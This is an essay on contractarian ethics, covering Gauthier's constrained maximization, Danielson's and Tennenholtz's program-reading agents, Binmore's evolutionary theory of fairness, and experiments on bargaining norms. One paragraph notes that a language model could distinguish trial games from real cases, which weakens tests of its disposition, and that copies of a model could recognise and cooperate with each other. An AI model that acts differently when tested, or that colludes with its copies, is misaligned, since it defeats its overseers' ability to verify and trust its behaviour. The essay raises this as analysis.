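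Gauthier derives rights from this baseline. In Rose's absence, Bill could have used his own body and abilities but not hers, so each has an exclusive right to their own. If Rose takes grain that Bill has grown, she has to make up his loss, though at this stage she doesn't owe him the market price. People may also fence off land for their exclusive use if this makes it more productive and leaves nobody worse off than before. The results can be very unequal, because Gauthier requires only that each person keep at least what they could have expected at the previous stage, and some people start with more strength or talent.

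The proviso can change the terms a lot. In the earlier example where Rose fenced off land on which Bill would have made 5, minimax relative concession gave him 4.8. Suppose Rose would have had nothing without the land. The proviso then moves the starting point from (4, 0) to (0, 5). From there Rose can gain at most 7.5 and Bill at most 3, and the rule gives each of them five-sixths of their maximum gain. Rose ends up with 6.25 and Bill with 7.5.

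### Does self-interest support the proviso?

Bill benefits, but Rose ends up worse off by more than 1, so she needs a reason to accept the proviso. Lehning quotes Gauthier as saying that rights are "the starting point for, and not the outcome of, agreement". Lehning objects that these rights are moral assumptions, which fit oddly into a theory meant to derive morality from agreement. He suggests adding an earlier agreement, in which people would settle their rights before bargaining over how to cooperate.

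That would be more consistent, but the earlier agreement would need a starting point too. If Rose's fence is part of that starting point, she can demand payment for taking it down. If it isn't, someone has already excluded the advantages of force, which is what the proviso does.

Gauthier has another way of reaching the same rule. He imagines an ideal chooser who wants the best for herself but doesn't know which person in society she is. Since she might turn out to be Bill, she forbids people to better themselves at others' expense. But Rose knows she isn't Bill, so she would need a reason to follow the advice of someone who doesn't know who she is. A wish to be impartial would be a reason, but it's the kind an error theorist can't assume Rose has.

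Koons considers a more practical argument. If bargains start from whatever people have managed to seize, everyone has an incentive to seize more and has to spend money on defence. In his illustration, two people get 3 each if neither preys on the other, and 2 each if both do. If only one does, the predator gets 4 and the victim 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both turn to predation and get 2. But if they agree in advance to ignore advantages gained this way, predation is a waste of effort, so neither attempts it and both get 3.

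This gives the strong a reason to ignore the results of actual predation but, as Koons points out, it doesn't support Gauthier's baseline in particular. People could estimate how each would do in a fight, given their natural strength and cunning, and bargain from that estimate. Weapons wouldn't count, so nobody would gain by buying them, but the strong would still get better terms than the weak. The proviso rules out both the fence and this imaginary fight, but the losses from conflict explain only why people would ignore the fence.

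The strong have a better reason to moderate their demands, which is that others might exclude them. Koons imagines one person who is dangerous but produces little, and two who are weaker but productive. If the dangerous person demands so much that the other two would do better without her, they can combine to confine or kill her. Gauthier similarly says that people won't cooperate with someone who claims what the others could produce among themselves. Koons thinks this limits how much a person can claim, even if the baseline for bargaining stays the same. He adds that in a large society one more member usually makes little difference to the others, so each person's share approaches what they add to the total, and the choice of baseline matters less.

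But the argument protects the weak only if they can combine and win. If Rose has a strong enough fence and enough guards, she has nothing to fear from Bill or his friends. To accept the proviso, she would then have to give up an advantage that nobody could take from her. An error theorist can say that Bill has excellent reason to want her to accept it, and that many people would feel better about a society that accepted it, but not that Rose is making a mistake if she refuses.

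### Refusing unfair terms

Bill could still act alone by refusing any deal based on the fence, even though refusing leaves him with nothing. Gauthier calls people who cooperate only on fair terms "narrowly compliant" and people who keep any agreement that leaves them better off "broadly compliant". He argues that narrow compliance is rational, because people who are known to accept anything invite others to offer them almost nothing. If everyone holds out for fair terms, no one gains by demanding more.

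Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman found a flaw in this argument, and Koons explains the flaw with a series of games. In one of them, three players each decide whether to demand an unfair share, hold out for a fair one, or accept any gain. If nobody is greedy, each player gets 5. If one of the other two is greedy and the other holds out, a player gets 2 by holding out, because she won't deal with the greedy one, and 3 by accepting any gain. If both the others are greedy, she gets 0 by holding out and 1 by accepting any gain. So holding out never gets her more than accepting any gain, and sometimes gets her less.

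Holding out does discourage greed, but everyone else shares that benefit. A person who accepts anything can enjoy a society in which greed is rare and still take an unfair deal when one comes along. Koons gives two people in this position the same payoffs as in the cap game. Each gets 2 if both hold out and 1 if both accept anything, but each does better by accepting, whatever the other does. They therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, the problem Gauthier's theory was meant to solve.

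Koons proposes that people should refuse unfair deals, refuse to deal with anyone who accepts them, refuse to deal with anyone who deals with those people, and so on. Koons defines this disposition in steps, because defining it as a disposition to cooperate only with people who have it would be circular. At step zero, a person refuses unfair terms. At each later step, she also refuses to deal with anyone who hasn't reached the step before. Someone with the full disposition has reached every step.

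With this amendment, Koons's payoffs for two people become:

| | Bill shuns | Bill accepts any gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rose shuns | 3, 3 | 0, 1 |
| Rose accepts any gain | 1, 0 | 2, 2 |

If Bill shuns, Rose now does better by shunning too. This makes fair dealing stable, which is what Gauthier needed. But accepting anything is also stable, and a person who starts shunning alone gets 0 instead of 2. With these figures, shunning is worthwhile only if the other person is more likely than not to do the same.

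Shunning also requires a lot of information about other people. A constrained maximizer only has to judge whether a partner will keep a deal, while Koons's agents have to judge what deals that partner accepts from other people and whom those people deal with. Members of a small trade association might know such things, but customers in a supermarket don't.

The larger difficulty is that the amendment would support almost any idea of fairness. Koons himself says that there are infinitely many versions of the disposition, one for each conception of a fair share, and that any of them would be stable if everyone had it. A group could decide that people of low birth deserve very little, and shun anyone who offers them more. A landowner who paid such workers more would lose his other business, so the rule would last. Koons suggests that people settle on whichever conception stands out, which is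 often the one they already have.

Even if everyone accepts Gauthier's rule, some people can get better terms by forming groups first. In another of Koons's examples, three people can choose a scheme that gives each of them 2, or one that gives two of them 3 and the third 1.5. If they bargain separately, each can claim at most 4, so the equal scheme gives each of them half and is the fair one. But if the two who would get 3 form a permanent bloc before talks begin, they can get 1 each without the third person. This raises their starting point, and they can now claim as much as 5. The same rule then selects the scheme that gives the third person 1.5, even though nobody has broken the rule or threatened anyone.

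### From a rational disposition to a rational act

Suppose Rose has the right disposition, Bill has recognized it, and he has already given her his cap. Gauthier thinks it is rational for her to now hand over hers. In his view, as MacIntosh summarizes it in *Two Gauthiers?*, it is rational to acquire the disposition because it gives the best results a person can achieve in practice, and once someone has it, it is rational to act on it.

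It is doubtful that an act is rational just because it was rational to acquire the disposition behind it. Derek Parfit imagined a man who takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that a robber's threats will have no effect on him. Taking the drug is rational, but that doesn't make the man's behaviour under its influence rational. A disposition to carry out terrible threats might also benefit someone, as long as nobody ever defied them. If somebody did, carrying out the threat could ruin everyone involved, and it would be odd to call that rational because the disposition had been likely to benefit the person who had it.

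Gauthier could use a narrower principle, that people should carry out a plan as long as doing so leaves them better off than if they had never adopted it. This would exclude the disastrous threat but cover Rose's swap, because she ends up with 2 and would have had 1 if Bill hadn't trusted her. It would also cover the stranger with the purse if the traveller chose him for his honesty and paid him for the errand. The principle fits our ordinary idea of keeping a bargain quite well, but a straightforward maximizer will still ask why the past should matter when she already has both caps.

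It may not matter whether we call Rose's act rational, provided she performs it. If she can't abandon her disposition, she will hand over the cap without needing another reason. But if she can reconsider at the last moment, she needs a reason, and Bill should have considered that before trusting her. Most people are probably somewhere in between. They find it hard to break their word but can do it if the prize is large enough. That is close to Mackie's view, and it makes upbringing more important than Gauthier's argument suggests.

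Another problem is that, unlike the agreement Rose made with Bill, Gauthier's bargain among all members of society never took place, so Dworkin's objection to hypothetical agreements applies to it. In 2013 Gauthier answered that since we can't hold the bargain, living by the terms it would have produced brings society as close as possible to a voluntary association. This gives a reason only to people who want to live in a voluntary association.

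### The 2013 revision

By then Gauthier had given up the idea that a rational act must come from a disposition that maximizes the agent's own payoff. In *Achieving Pareto-Optimality*, Gauthier (2013) argues that the rational outcome of an interaction "answers to optimality rather than maximization". An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no alternative would benefit one person without hurting another. People who each pursue their own advantage sometimes reach such an outcome, as Adam Smith's invisible hand is supposed to ensure, but in some interactions, including the prisoner's dilemma, they don't. In such cases, Gauthier thinks, reason requires people to do their part in an agreed optimal outcome if others do theirs, instead of looking for the best reply to what the others are doing.

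Rose's reason to hand over her cap is therefore that swapping is better for both of them than keeping what they have. It no longer depends on whether having a certain disposition raises her average payoff. Gauthier finds it implausible that everyone could act rationally and still miss out on benefits that would have left nobody worse off.

The revision removes the awkward step from dispositions to acts, but it assumes much of what the older theory was meant to prove. Rose and Bill both do better if both give, but Rose does better still if Bill gives and she doesn't. She can agree that the pair has done badly when both keep their caps, and answer that she was choosing for herself and nobody was choosing for the pair. To show that she has reasoned badly, Gauthier needs the premise that people should assess their choices jointly, and anyone who doesn't already think that way can reject it.

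The idea of acting together is even harder to apply in a large population. *The Gauthier Contract* (2017) tests the revised theory on "civic defection", citizens' withdrawal from public institutions. A citizen can use the roads and collect a pension whether or not she votes or goes to meetings. Telling her what everyone could gain by participating doesn't show that her own participation would make any difference.

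The revision also brings Gauthier closer to the kind of authority that error theorists deny. His older argument was about how people could get more of what they wanted. In *Rational Deliberation*, a review of Gauthier's selected writings, Hurley reports that in the later essays Gauthier calls his position Kantian naturalism and speaks of "imperatives of agreement" that have categorical force. Mackie objected to requirements that are supposed to bind people whatever they want, and Gauthier may have brought these back as requirements of reason.

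He tries to avoid this by tying the imperatives to social practices. Hurley explains the idea with Gauthier's comparison between morality and friendship. A true friend treats a friend's needs as reasons to act, without checking each time whether helping will bring some personal benefit. Only people like this can have the benefits of friendship. In the same way, someone who counts a promise as a reason only when keeping it benefits them isn't a true cooperator, and misses the benefits that true cooperators can have. People can still judge a practice by whether it benefits them, but that isn't the only standard.

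An error theorist can accept most of this. It is a fact about chess that bishops must move diagonally, and the rule binds anyone playing chess, whatever they would like to do with a bishop. It doesn't bind someone using the pieces as paperweights. If Gauthier's imperatives have this kind of force, they need no strange moral properties, and they don't bind a person who would rather not join in. If he means that such a person is also making an error of reason, an error theorist should ask what the error is. If the answer appeals to what the person wants, we are back to the 1986 argument, which needs people to be translucent, and if it doesn't, Mackie's complaint applies.

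Gauthier didn't think existing societies met his standard. He wrote that in most of them an elite group of men takes most of the benefits, which is neither efficient nor fair. His later essays keep his rule for sharing gains but rename it maximin proportionate gain. Under this rule, the smallest share anyone gets of their possible gain must be as large as it can be. He could therefore criticize an actual bargain on behalf of the people who do worst out of it, if they have something to contribute. On his view, a person who adds nothing to the gains has no claim to any of them, which troubles even sympathetic readers.

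### Programs that read each other

The condition on *p* and *q* is hard for people to meet because faces are unreliable evidence of whether someone will cooperate. Computer programs are easier to inspect. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), the philosopher Peter Danielson explored a prisoner's dilemma whose players are programs that can read and run each other before they move.

Software also makes it harder to change one's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when people announce conditional intentions, it is unclear why anyone should expect them to follow through if they would benefit by not doing so. A program that will run exactly as written cannot reconsider later, so there is no gap between having a disposition and acting on it.

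Reading another program can cause its own problems. Suppose a program is written to give its cap if and only if the other program would give. When it meets a copy of itself, each has to compute the other's move, which depends on its own, and they may run forever without moving. And if one program always copies its opponent's move while the other always does the opposite of its opponent's, no pair of moves satisfies both.

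Danielson built a working approximation of a constrained maximizer that cooperates with its own copies and keeps its cap when it meets a program that always keeps its own. He also built a "reciprocal cooperator", which cooperates only with programs whose cooperation depends on its own. The two programs do equally well against themselves and each other, but differ when they meet a program that gives its cap to everyone. The constrained maximizer swaps and gets 2, while the reciprocal cooperator keeps its cap, because it would receive a cap whatever it did, and gets 3.

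This result is awkward for Gauthier. If the argument for being moral is that it benefits the agent, Danielson's second program has the better claim to be rational, yet it exploits any harmless agent that lets it. Gauthier would need to show that exploiting the harmless makes others less willing to cooperate, which might be true if enough of them shunned programs that did it.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz made the general idea precise and called it program equilibrium. Each player submits a program that receives the other player's code as input, and the programs then play the game. The players are in equilibrium if neither could do better by submitting a different program. Suppose Rose and Bill both submit a program that gives away its player's cap if the other program is identical to itself, and otherwise keeps it. They swap and get 2 each. If Rose submits anything else,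 Bill's program keeps his cap and she gets at most 1. So swapping is an equilibrium even though the game is played only once and no sovereign enforces the swap.

Requiring identical code is fragile, since an extra space would prevent a swap. A sturdier program gives its cap without looking one time in a hundred. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would play against it, and does the same. When two copies meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches a copy that gives without looking, so both give. A program that always keeps its cap gets 1.02 on average against this one, when it could have had 2 by swapping.

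These programs are far better at ensuring that a bargain is kept than at settling its terms. Suppose Rose submits a program that gives her cap with a chance of 60 per cent if Bill's program is certain to give his, and otherwise keeps it. If Bill goes along with this, he gets 1.2 and Rose gets 2.4. If he doesn't, he gets 1. If Bill's program gives his cap to Rose's program and to no other, this is an equilibrium too, because neither player can do better by changing programs alone. If Rose can commit herself before Bill does, and he knows it, he can resist only by refusing a small gain, as someone holding out for fair terms does in Gauthier's theory.

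Real software meets Gauthier's condition if others can learn its disposition from what they can see. They can do this for a short program by reading its code, as long as they can also verify that the same code will run and that nobody will replace it afterwards. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that neither people nor other models can read as a set of intentions, and that behaviour can change with the instructions the model receives. Someone with access to a model can run it through many trial games, as Danielson's programs ran each other, but the trials are weaker evidence if the model can distinguish them from real cases.

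Tests in which language models write programs for a game and read their opponents' programs measure something narrower. When a model writes a cooperative program, its opponent can see what that program will do. But if the model can submit a different program in the next game, or act outside the game, the opponent has learned about one commitment and not about a general disposition. That may still be enough for two parties who need only one deal. Recognizing a general disposition is easiest between copies of the same model, which can expect to behave alike if they know they have the same instructions. In Gauthier's terms, *p* could be close to 1 among the copies while *q* remained high for a person dealing with any of them.

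## Binmore: fairness as a way of choosing between stable arrangements

Gauthier tried to show that Rose should hand over her cap even if she and Bill will never meet again. The British game theorist Ken Binmore thinks this is hopeless, because Rose does better by keeping the cap, whatever Bill does. In his view, people cooperate because they expect to go on dealing with one another, and fairness helps them settle on one of the many ways they could cooperate. He set out the theory in *Natural Justice* (2005), a shorter version of his two-volume *Game Theory and the Social Contract*. In *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon* (2006), he presents it as an attempt to carry out Mackie's programme using anthropology and game theory.

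Binmore doubts that people have built-in dispositions like the one Gauthier describes. He asks why evolution would have preserved them and points out that in laboratory experiments nearly everyone ends up cheating after playing the prisoner's dilemma for money about ten times. He therefore looks for arrangements that self-interested people would keep without such dispositions.

### The repeated game of life

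Binmore calls all of people's dealings with one another over time "the game of life". Its rules are facts about the world, such as who is physically able to do what, so people can't break them the way they can break laws and moral rules. Binmore (2007), in *The Origins of Fair Play*, adds that police officers and judges are players too, and that a society won't work for long if their duties conflict with their interests. Since nobody outside the game enforces laws and moral rules, he thinks a social contract can last only if it is an equilibrium.

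The prisoner's dilemma that Binmore uses has the same payoffs as the cap game. Suppose Rose and Bill play repeatedly, with a 90 per cent chance of another round after each one. Each gives their cap until the other keeps theirs, and from then on always keeps it. They can expect ten rounds, so Rose can expect a total of 20 if she cooperates. If she keeps her cap in the first round, she gets 3 then and 1 in each of the nine further rounds she can expect, a total of 12. Cooperating is better for her whenever the chance of another round is above one half. Bill's threat to stop giving is believable because keeping his cap is his best reply to someone who keeps hers.

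The folk theorem, which several game theorists discovered independently in the early 1950s, extends this result to other games and other ways of cooperating. When the same players repeat a game indefinitely, any average payoffs they could produce together can be sustained in equilibrium, as long as each player gets more than the worst the others could force on them. The players must also care enough about the future and be able to see what the others do. The worst Bill can do to Rose is keep his cap, and then she keeps hers and gets 1. So any arrangement that gives each of them more than 1 on average can last.

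| Arrangement | Rose's average | Bill's average |
|---|---|---|
| Both always give | 2 | 2 |
| Bill always gives, Rose gives four times in five | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Bill always gives, Rose gives three times in five | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Rose always gives, Bill gives three times in five | 1.2 | 2.4 |

All four are efficient, and there are infinitely many others like them. The third is the same lopsided deal that Rose's program offered Bill, and he still gets only 1 if he refuses it.

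Real punishments are usually milder than ending all cooperation. Traders in the Antwerp diamond market, who hand stones to one another without contracts, do exclude anyone they suspect of cheating. But among friends and neighbours, Binmore writes, people mostly punish by turning a shoulder slightly away or giving a gruffer greeting, often without noticing. Foragers who have had enough of someone's behaviour first laugh at him, then stop speaking to him, and expel him only if he persists.

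Binmore's theory explains cooperation only where people can watch one another and expect to meet again, so it doesn't cover the dying traveller's purse.

### Why stability isn't enough

Hobbes and Gauthier mainly asked how cooperation is possible at all. The folk theorem shows that it is possible in so many ways that people need some means of choosing among them. Binmore gives the example of a honeymoon couple, Adam and Eve, who lose each other in New York without having agreed whether to spend the evening at a boxing match or the ballet. Adam gets 2 if they both go to the boxing and 1 if they both go to the ballet, Eve gets the reverse, and both get 0 if they go to different places. Meeting at either event is an equilibrium. If they faced the same choice every day, they could alternate between the two events and average 1.5 each, which would also be an equilibrium.

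Talking doesn't always help people move to a better equilibrium. In another of Binmore's examples, the Stag Hunt, Adam and Eve get 4 each if both cooperate and 2 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that person gets 0 and the other gets 3. Suppose they are used to not cooperating, and Adam promises to change. He wants Eve to cooperate whether or not he means it, because her cooperation raises his payoff from 0 to 4 if he keeps his promise and from 2 to 3 if he breaks it. He would make the same promise in either case, so Eve can't learn from it whether he will cooperate.

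Binmore thinks our foraging ancestors had no leaders to choose an arrangement for everyone, and he suggests that fairness evolved as a way to choose one without them. He has small problems in mind, such as who goes through a door first, how long each person gets to speak, and whose turn it is to wash the dishes. People solve most of these without noticing there was a problem. He says people are fair for much the same reason that the French drive on the right, which is that any solution is better than none.

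Binmore's main evidence is that foraging societies as far apart as Greenland and the Kalahari Desert all shared food, especially meat, very equally and tolerated no bosses. People in these societies weren't especially generous, and they hoarded food when they thought they could get away with it. In some groups, a person could take food from anyone the others agreed had too much. But the similarity may be partly due to circumstances these societies had in common. Meat spoils, and people who move camp can't store much of it, so sharing would make sense for them even without an inherited sense of fairness.

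### From sharing food to the original position

John Rawls asked what principles people would agree to behind a "veil of ignorance", which hides from them who they will be in the society they are designing. He called this imagined situation the original position and defended it on Kantian grounds. But Binmore thinks it appeals to people because they already unconsciously use something like it to decide what is fair.

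He traces it to insurance against hunger. Vampire bats die after several nights without blood. The biologist Gerald Wilkinson reported that a bat that has fed will regurgitate blood for a hungry roostmate, and is much more likely to do so if that roostmate has helped it before. Two foragers could gain from a similar arrangement. Neither knows who will come home with food tomorrow, so both have reason to want the unlucky one to get a share.

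The original position requires more imagination, because Adam has to pretend that he might turn out to be Eve. Binmore guesses that food-sharing began within families, whose members already cared about one another's welfare. People then began treating some strangers as honorary relatives. This was a mistake, but it sometimes happened to produce a stable way of cooperating with them, so the habit survived.

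To choose behind the veil, people need what Binmore calls empathetic preferences, preferences between being one person in one situation and being another person in another. Ślepowroński's *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy. The Case of Ken Binmore* gives Binmore's example of someone who would rather be Eve wearing a fig leaf than Adam eating an apple. The person comparing the two has to judge by Eve's modesty and Adam's taste for apples, not by their own tastes. They don't have to care about Eve or Adam, just as a good poker player has to see the game from an opponent's point of view without wishing him well.

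The economist John Harsanyi showed that, under mild conditions, a person's empathetic preferences amount to an exchange rate between Adam's units of utility and Eve's. Binmore expresses this rate by giving each person a number, which he calls a social index. He thinks the indices for relatives depend on kinship, so that Adam counts a full cousin's welfare as an eighth of his own. People learn the indices for everyone else by imitating those they admire. These indices therefore differ between cultures, and between situations within a culture, although people use them in the same way everywhere. Binmore compares this to French and Japanese, which he thinks share a deep structure with all other human languages.

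### Why nobody can enforce the utilitarian bargain

Harsanyi argued that people in the original position would choose a utilitarian arrangement, while Rawls argued that they would give priority to the worst off. Binmore thinks that Harsanyi's reasoning is correct if somebody will enforce the result, and that something close to Rawls's conclusion follows if nobody will.

Rose and Bill's joint project from earlier shows roughly why. Suppose the disagreement point is (0, 0) and, by local custom, one unit of Rose's utility counts the same as one of Bill's. The agreement (6, 8) has the largest total. Someone with an equal chance of being Rose or Bill would get 7 from it on average, compared with 6.67 from the egalitarian agreement. If an outside power will hold the parties to their choice, they should choose (6, 8).

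Without that power, whoever turns out to be Rose gets 6 and would prefer to go behind the veil again, since another draw is worth 7 on average. Binmore allows her to demand a new draw because nothing binds her to the first result, and the next person to become Rose could do the same. The parties can avoid these repeated demands only by choosing an agreement that gives both roles the same gain, and the best of these is (6.67, 6.67).

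In general, Binmore arrives at the weighted egalitarian solution, with the social indices fixing the ratio of the gains:

(*x*₁ − *s*₁)/*w*₁ = (*x*₂ − *s*₂)/*w*₂

Here *x* is what a person gets from the agreement, *s* is what they get without one, and *w* is their index. A person with a higher index gets more. Under the utilitarian rule, which maximizes *x*₁/*w*₁ + *x*₂/*w*₂, a higher index is a disadvantage. Psychologists who study sharing have found that people tend to match each person's gain to what they consider that person's worth.

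Harsanyi and Rawls both assumed that people would keep to the deal out of "moral commitment" or a "natural duty" to be just. An error theorist should agree with Binmore that we can't simply invent such a commitment or duty. In *On Playing Fair*, Dore (1997) considers Binmore's derivation the first real alternative to the utilitarian one.

It depends heavily on the right to another draw. The real Rose can't become Bill, so the 7 she hopes for is imaginary. She could threaten to stop cooperating, but then she would get 0, which is worse than the 6 she has. Her demand can influence other people only if they already regard an appeal to the veil as a proper way to settle disputes. Binmore therefore needs his evolutionary story to explain both why people would regard it that way and why they find the idea attractive.

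The economist Robert Sugden, whose comments appeared with Binmore's lecture, doubts that people calculate anything like this. A driver who wants to turn across the traffic at a crossroads lets the first car to arrive go first because he expects others to do the same, not because he has imagined a bargain behind a veil. He comes to think of people who break this rule as unfair. Binmore agrees that such rules grow gradually, but insists that Harsanyi and Rawls discovered something real about how fairness works. He also predicts that all fairness norms in settled societies will respond in the same way to need, effort, ability and status. This would be a good test, because rules that spread only because they are simple and familiar needn't respond to these things at all.

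### Where power enters

Rawls used the veil to stop people's existing advantages from influencing the terms. Binmore lets those advantages in. His disagreement point is society's current arrangement, however it came about, so anyone who is already well off starts the bargaining with an advantage. He has no rule like Gauthier's proviso, which would make Rose give up what she gained by fencing off Bill's land.

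The social indices also come to reflect power. Binmore expects cultural evolution to change them until the egalitarian solution coincides with the Nash solution, which he predicts rational people would reach in open bargaining. In the joint project, the Nash solution is (6, 8) when both get nothing without a deal, so the indices would settle in the ratio 3 to 4. If Rose then gets an outside income of 4, people will at first apply the old indices, but later the indices will change too.

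| Situation | Ratio of indices, Rose to Bill | Rose gets | Bill gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has an outside income | 3 to 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Rose has 4, old indices | 3 to 4 | 7.6 | 4.8 |
| Rose has 4, new indices | 1 to 2 | 7 | 6 |

Bill recovers part of his loss as the indices adjust, but he never gets back to 8. Once the indices have finished adjusting, both people get exactly what hard bargaining would have given them. Fairness then saves them the trouble of arguing but gives Bill no protection beyond what his bargaining power already gave him. Fairness can change the terms only while the indices are out of date, and then it may help either side.

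Rose's share of the gains also shrinks as her starting position improves, although her total rises. This resembles Binmore's prediction that people will think it fair for someone of high status to receive a smaller share than someone of lower status. But in his own example, a poor relative at an eighteenth-century dinner table would be in trouble for taking a generous helping, which seems to contradict the prediction.

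Binmore thinks nobody would have achieved anything by urging the abolition of slavery in classical times, when even Aristotle believed some people were slaves by nature. He says reformers should work out which other equilibria they could reach with the power they have, and then push for the one they prefer. He admits he has no moral authority for his own preferences, but says nobody else has any either.

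### What experimental subjects came to call fair

If ideas of fairness adjust to whatever arrangement people have settled on, we should be able to observe it. In *Focal Points and Bargaining*, Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues (1993) had 252 University of Michigan students play a computer bargaining game in groups of 12. In each game, two players secretly demanded a number of lottery tickets. If the demands were compatible, both players got what they asked for. Otherwise, both got nothing. Each ticket added one percentage point to a player's chance of winning $10 at the end of a set of ten games.

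The game favoured player I, who could get up to 10 tickets while player II could get at most 5. Subjects changed partners after every game and spent about half their time in each role. They first played ten practice games against computer opponents, whose demands moved towards one of four solutions. They then played 40 games against one another. Most groups had a display showing how many tickets each possible demand would win on average if the others repeated their last demands.

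| Solution used in training | Tickets for player I | Tickets for player II | Average over both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal gains | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 6.8 | 3.4 | 5.1 |
| Nash | 8.4 | 2.9 | 5.65 |
| Utilitarian | 9.9 | 2.1 | 6 |

Training could get groups to start near any of the four solutions, though the utilitarian one was the hardest to establish. But groups trained on equal gains ended up about 2.6 tickets away from that solution, and groups trained on the utilitarian solution ended up about 1.5 tickets away from theirs. The researchers had blurred the limit on the players' combined demands, so slightly excessive demands sometimes succeeded. This left only 12 worthwhile equilibria, in which player I demanded between 6.3 and 9.3 tickets. Of the four solutions, only the Kalai–Smorodinsky and Nash solutions lay within this range. The typical player moved towards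 the best available reply even when doing so gained them only a fraction of a penny. Groups without the helpful display behaved much the same way.

After the games, the researchers asked what would be a fair amount for each player. Groups tended to name whatever they had ended up doing. When a group's typical final demand for player I was one ticket higher, the amount it called fair was one ticket higher on average. Final demands accounted for 73 per cent of the variation between groups in what they called fair, but only 14 per cent of the variation between individuals. Asked whether people ought to "play fair" in such a situation, 35 per cent said yes, and the rest thought it acceptable for people to use whatever bargaining power they had.

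Remarkably, a session of about half an hour had this effect. But every subject played both roles, so an unequal split didn't leave anyone permanently worse off. Moving from equal gains to the Nash solution raised everybody's average from 4.1 to 5.65. People who were always player II might have been slower to call 2.9 tickets fair.

The result also casts some doubt on the idea that people use fairness to choose between equilibria. The experiment was close to the situation in Binmore's theory, since subjects didn't know which role they would have next and nobody could enforce an agreement. As he would predict, the utilitarian solution didn't last, although it would have given everyone the most. But equal gains didn't last either. Binmore could reply that the blurred limit left few equilibria to choose from, and that he expects fairness to follow the Nash solution eventually. Even so, the subjects'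 behaviour seems to have shaped their idea of fairness more than the reverse.

### Mistakes, cheats and concern for others

Gintis (2006), in *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice*, objects that the equilibria of the folk theorem are unstable when a game has several players, because a group won't necessarily return to equilibrium after something goes wrong. Suppose, as an illustration, that each person's honest behaviour looks like cheating in 2 per cent of rounds, and that people stop cooperating as soon as anyone seems to have cheated. Two people will then cooperate for about 25 rounds on average, but a group of ten for only five or six. Milder punishments, which Binmore thinks are normal among people who know each other, would make cooperation last longer, but they would also make cheating less risky.

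Gintis thinks people cooperate because they have evolved to be "strong reciprocators", who reward kindness and punish cheats even when they gain nothing by it. Binmore accepts that people sometimes do this in experiments but thinks they are following habits from everyday life, where they usually meet again. He compares them to a young jackdaw that the zoologist Konrad Lorenz saw go through the motions of bathing on a marble table. The people in these experiments become more selfish as they learn how the experiment works.

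In *The evolution of fairness norms*, Seabright (2006) agrees with Gintis and adds a dilemma. If foragers could watch one another closely enough to catch nearly every cheat, they could also have bargained openly, and a sense of fairness would only have put people at a disadvantage. If they couldn't, selfish people would often have cheated unseen. For example, someone who found honey while alone in the forest could eat some and hide the rest.

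Binmore has a reasonable answer to the first half of this. He says fairness evolved for situations where people can't bargain face to face, and even people who see each other all day don't have time to negotiate over every meal. Seabright replies that a group could settle its rules at an occasional meeting. But people at a meeting can't foresee every case, and they would still need a quick way to deal with new ones. The second half is harder to answer, because hunters do spend a lot of time out of sight.

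Seabright's solution is that people care a little about treating others as they have been treated. A few people who really do can have a large effect, because selfish people will then imitate them to gain a reputation for being trustworthy. He thinks courts and police forces can cope with some officials who care only about themselves, but would collapse if every official were like that. The philosopher Don Ross defends Binmore's view in the same journal issue, arguing that such concern is too small, unsystematic and unreliable to build a theory on. Seabright agrees that it is usually small but denies that it is unsystematic. He notes that selfishness doesn't take over in the same way in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a division and both get nothing if the other rejects it.

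I think Seabright has the better argument, and an error theorist can accept his amendment, since wanting to repay kindness is a desire like any other. The amendment also affects how to deal with cheating. If people were purely selfish, the remedy would always be closer watching or harsher punishment. But Seabright cites evidence that heavier penalties for tax evasion sometimes reduce compliance, because honest taxpayers take them as a sign that many others are cheating.

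### Can the theory justify anything?

For Binmore, justice means keeping to the social contract a society actually has. Widerquist (2009), in *Review of Ken Binmore, Natural Justice*, points out that a slave who tries to escape would then be acting immorally, even though he never accepted the contract and gains nothing from it. Binmore says relativists are free to campaign for any reform they like, simply because they like it. Widerquist answers that this is true only where there is freedom of speech; in the American South, speaking out against slavery also broke the rules.

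An error theorist can escape this conclusion more easily than Binmore can. The slave is breaking a rule, and others will punish him if they catch him, but it doesn't follow that he has any reason to obey when he can get away safely. Calling him "immoral" adds only the suggestion of an authority that Binmore himself denies, so Binmore would do better not to use the word this way.

Binmore also hopes that people will use the original position to settle large political questions, provided they use it as they do in small ones. Ślepowroński argues that Binmore's theory gives us reasons not to. Binmore often warns against applying a rule outside the setting where it evolved, and says it is "highly misleading" to generalize from small, close-knit groups to a whole society. A norm for dividing today's meat may suit a camp of foragers but work badly in an economy where people have to save and invest.

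Binmore doesn't compare fairness with other ways of coordinating, either, such as prices in markets or the chain of command in armies, which don't require anyone to imagine being someone else. Ślepowroński would keep fairness for local matters, such as sharing a common resource, and leave much of the rest to these methods. Binmore's best reply is that people won't consent to a reform that seems unfair to them, however efficient it is. That is a good reason to take existing ideas of fairness into account, but it doesn't show that those ideas should decide the outcome.

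Ślepowroński also discusses the philosopher Cyril Hédoin's worry that people may stop following fairness norms once they learn that past power relations helped to form them. Binmore thinks this is no more likely than our bodies falling apart because we have changed our minds about physics. He is probably right about some norms. A driver in France who learns that the choice of side was an accident still wants to drive on the same side as everyone else. But as with Harman's weak duty to aid, people who have always received less may press for better terms once they learn that the old terms only reflected past bargaining power.

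## Models of groups with unequal power

Binmore thinks people use a sense of fairness to choose among stable arrangements. Other game theorists leave fairness out and ask what people would end up demanding if they only copied those who did well or learned from experience. In these models, a population of similar people usually comes to divide things equally. But if people can see who belongs to which group, one group often ends up with less. A group with little power or few members is often more likely to be the one that gets less.

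### The demand game

Most of these models use a simplified version of John Nash's demand game, which Binmore and his colleagues adapted for their experiment. Rose and Bill have 10 units to divide, and each secretly demands 4, 5 or 6. If the demands add up to more than 10, both get only their disagreement payoffs, which are 0 in the basic version. In each pair of payoffs, Rose's comes first.

| | Bill demands 4 | Bill demands 5 | Bill demands 6 |
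|---|---|---|---|
| Rose demands 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 5 | 4, 6 |
| Rose demands 5 | 5, 4 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Rose demands 6 | 6, 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

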